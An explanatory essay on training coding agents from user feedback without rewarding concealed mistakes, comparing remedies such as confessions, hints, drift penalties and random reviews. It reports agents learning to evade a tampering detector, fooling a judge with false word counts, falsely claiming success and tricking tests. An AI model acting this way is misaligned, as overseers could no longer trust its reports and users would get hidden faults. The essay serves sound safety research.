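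Neither method exposes a well-hidden fault, so the developer needs tests, or a reviewer who sees the commands, errors and code as well as the result. This raises the noticing rate and avoids having to model what the user saw and believed. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for correct work misled people far less often. However, once an automated reviewer's verdict counts towards the reward, the agent can learn to evade it. The tampering detector worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it moved the blocks a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes. The filter in the booking experiment failed in a similar way.

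### Paying for honesty separately

An agent often has information about its own failures that a reviewer would need hours to find, such as a test it skipped. Ordinary training does little to encourage it to report this. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Across runs, the success rate ranged only from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another set of runs, the only difference was how the computer grouped its calculations, which changed the rounding errors, and the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%.

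OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes rewarding a model directly for admitting what it did wrong. After answering, the model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

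*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that deceives the judge of its work might still be honest with the judge of its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests then has the higher expected reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest admission comes with evidence and is easy to check. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, they earn more reward on average than lies.

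In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge to score a model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by printing false word counts after them. Its confessions still became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of these failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, a version of GPT-5 broke its instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it had broken them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations. A later analysis by Barak and colleagues found that training made explicit admissions more common on most tests but less common on one, where the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't always say why.

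Confessions raise the noticing rate if somebody reads them, but they don't change the error rate. Most of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, which is a serious limitation for silent defects, because an agent that doesn't know the reset link works twice can't confess it. If the agent reports that the work is fine, checking that report is as hard as checking the code.

A developer who uses confessions in a product also has to keep the correction reward from discouraging them. If the agent admits that it skipped a test and the user then corrects the work, a penalty for that correction punishes the admission, so corrections that follow an admission should carry no penalty. Any direct reward for admissions should also start before the model stops making them, because Feng and colleagues found in their coding experiments that such a reward can strengthen existing admissions but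 can't bring them back once they have stopped.

### Using corrections as instructions

A penalty signals that the user disliked something but doesn't specify a better action. It also makes every uncorrected alternative relatively more rewarding, including a hidden mistake. For Composer 2.5, Cursor instead used textual hints to show the model what to do at the point where it went wrong.

If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a reminder at that turn listing the available tools, and the model learns from it much as the agent in OpenClaw-RL learns from its hints. The reminder might lower the probability of calling the missing tool from 30% to 1% and raise that of calling a valid one from 40% to 80%. Training then moves the model towards the new probabilities for that turn only. Cursor also used the method on coding style and communication, but it hasn't published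 figures for how much the hints helped.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply the same idea directly to what users write next. Each token of the original reply receives the score

log [ π(token | request, user's next message) / π(token | request) ]

which is negative if the model would have been less likely to write that token had it known the user's response. After training on about 14,000 real conversations selected for informative feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 14.0 to 15.5 on a benchmark of hard, mostly mathematical and coding requests. With randomly chosen conversations, it fell to 13.4. These benchmarks don't measure hidden mistakes.

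Using such hints alone would remove much of the incentive to hide mistakes, because work that gets no reply produces no update. Some incentive would remain, though, because when the next message was about something else, the scores were usually close to zero but sometimes slightly positive. A user who moves on without noticing a mistake may therefore still reinforce it a little. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users may encourage misleading answers.

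A hint that describes only a symptom can also teach the model to hide mistakes. If the user writes "customers are seeing an error page", the model may become more likely to suppress the error than to fix its cause. A hint from someone who has diagnosed the fault is safer, but it can contain too much detail. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that giving the model the full solution transfers worst, while hints of intermediate detail seem to work best. A model given the full solution can learn shortcuts that depend on information it won't have in use.

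Composer 2.5 may have a weaker incentive to hide mistakes, but the incentive remains because Cursor kept the reward for the whole session alongside the hints. Dropping that reward could make the agent learn more slowly. When Wang and colleagues used hints alone, their agent took almost three times as many sessions to satisfy its simulated users as it did with both hints and scores, though this is only a rough guide to the effect on a coding agent.

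### Reducing the pressure

The developer can also keep the correction reward but reduce its weight, which helps only if another reward favours accuracy. Without one, if each correction subtracts 0.1 instead of 1, Agent B, which hides its mistakes, still scores higher than the more accurate Agent A, by 0.0015 per task instead of 0.015. Even with another reward for accuracy, a small weight can visibly change behaviour. Meta found that giving heart reactions a weight of 0.1 nearly tripled its chatbot's goodbyes.

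A penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far any reward can change behaviour. The strength of this penalty is λ = 1/β in Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy. Training multiplies the odds of a habit by exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is the extra reward the habit earns. Suppose an agent discards errors in 10% of its programs and earns an extra reward of 0.5 for doing so. Training raises that share to 45% if λ is 0.25, but only to 15% if λ is 1. The penalty would hold back a useful habit just as much if it had the same starting rate and earned the same extra reward.

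Feng and colleagues reduced this drawback by applying the penalty only to failed answers in the correct format. In a model of 7 billion parameters, over 19 pairs of training runs, the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the share it did not mention fell from 21% to 2%. The share of puzzles solved rose by 6.9 percentage points. In a smaller model, admissions became more consistent between runs but no more frequent on average, and on a second task the success rate fell by about 8 points. The penalty preserves whatever tendency the original model has to admit or conceal failures.

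The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a drift penalty in Cursor's simulated training as well, but doesn't report its effect on hidden mistakes.

For interruptions, the developer can go further and use them only for evaluation. The agent then gets no reward for avoiding the person who can stop it, and the interruption rate stays more useful as a measure because training doesn't target it directly. But the agent also loses whatever it would have learned from being stopped, which in RLIF's robot experiments was the entire task. The developer should still keep interrupted sessions in the training data, with a reward from tests or a reviewer, to avoid the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warn about.

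### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | Raises the noticing rate | Regret of 23% instead of 64% among shoppers | Simulating use, or waiting for real outcomes | Consequences that the simulation omits |
| MONA | Removes the reward for using one step to hide faults in another | Better code on unseen tests | Good strategies that the overseer can't foresee | Faults within a single step |
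| Decoupled approval | Removes the reward for tampering that raises all feedback equally | Tampering in 6% of episodes instead of 18% | Judging actions the agent didn't take | Mistakes that look good to the approver |
| Confessions | Raise the noticing rate | Unadmitted violations in 4.4% of test cases | A second output and a judge for it | Mistakes the agent doesn't know about |
| Corrections as hints | Lower the error rate for faults that users describe | Small benchmark gains | Slower learning if hints replace scores | Faults that draw no comment |
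| Small weight on corrections | Lowers the weight | Unwanted effects at Meta even at 0.1 | Slower learning from users | No protection without a reward for accuracy |
| Drift penalty | Slows changes in both error and noticing rates | False success claims halved in one model | Up to 8 points of task success in a small model | Bad habits already present |
| Interruptions for evaluation only | Sets their weight to zero | Follows from the incentive, with no direct test | Lessons from being stopped | Incentives from other corrections |

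### A combined reward for agents A and B

Suppose training gives an agent a penalty of 1 for each correction. Agent A gets 10% of tasks wrong and is corrected on 9.5% of all tasks, so it averages −0.095 per task. Agent B gets 20% wrong but is corrected on only 8% of all tasks, so it averages −0.08. Training therefore favours B, even though it gets twice as many tasks wrong.

Suppose the developer makes three changes:

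- Each correction costs 0.2 instead of 1.
- Reviewers with the full record check a random 5% of tasks, and each task in which they find a mistake costs 20. The large penalty makes up for the small sample, so the average cost is 1 for every mistake they would find if they checked everything.
- The agent writes an honest report after each task, and a separate reward for that report has no effect on the reward for the work.

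The table shows the average reward for the work if reviewers catch 80% of A's mistakes and neither agent has admitted any.

| | Agent A | Agent B, reviewers catch 80% | Agent B, reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | −0.019 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Mistakes found in review | −0.080 | −0.160 | −0.080 |
| Total | −0.099 | −0.176 | −0.096 |

If reviews are equally effective for both, A scores well above B, and it would still score higher if the penalty for each correction were 1. But if B hides its mistakes so well that reviewers catch only 40% of them, B again scores slightly higher. The two score equally when reviewers catch 41.5% of B's mistakes. Using corrections only as hints, with no penalty, would lower that figure to 40%, so the quality of the review matters far more than the weight on corrections.

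Honest reports help users directly. If B learns to admit half of the mistakes that users would otherwise miss, the number of unnoticed mistakes falls from 16 to 8 per 100 tasks. The reward has to depend on the report's accuracy, so that a correct report of sound work is rewarded as much as an admission. A bonus of 1 for each admitted mistake would instead add up to 0.20 per task to B's reward and 0.10 to A's, which is enough to make B's reward higher than A's again. Reviewers should also judge the work before reading the report, because an admission would otherwise lower the agent's reward.

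Random reviews make the reward noisy. If reviewers catch 80% of both agents' mistakes, the developer would need about 6,300 tasks from each agent, 315 of them reviewed, to distinguish A from B with 80% reliability. An automated reviewer could check every task and remove most of this noise, but the agent would have many more chances to learn which mistakes the reviewer misses. Humans could regularly recheck a sample of the automated reviewer's verdicts, and the developer could plant defects to see whether the catch rate was approaching 41.5%. To raise that rate, reviewers can run the code as its users would.
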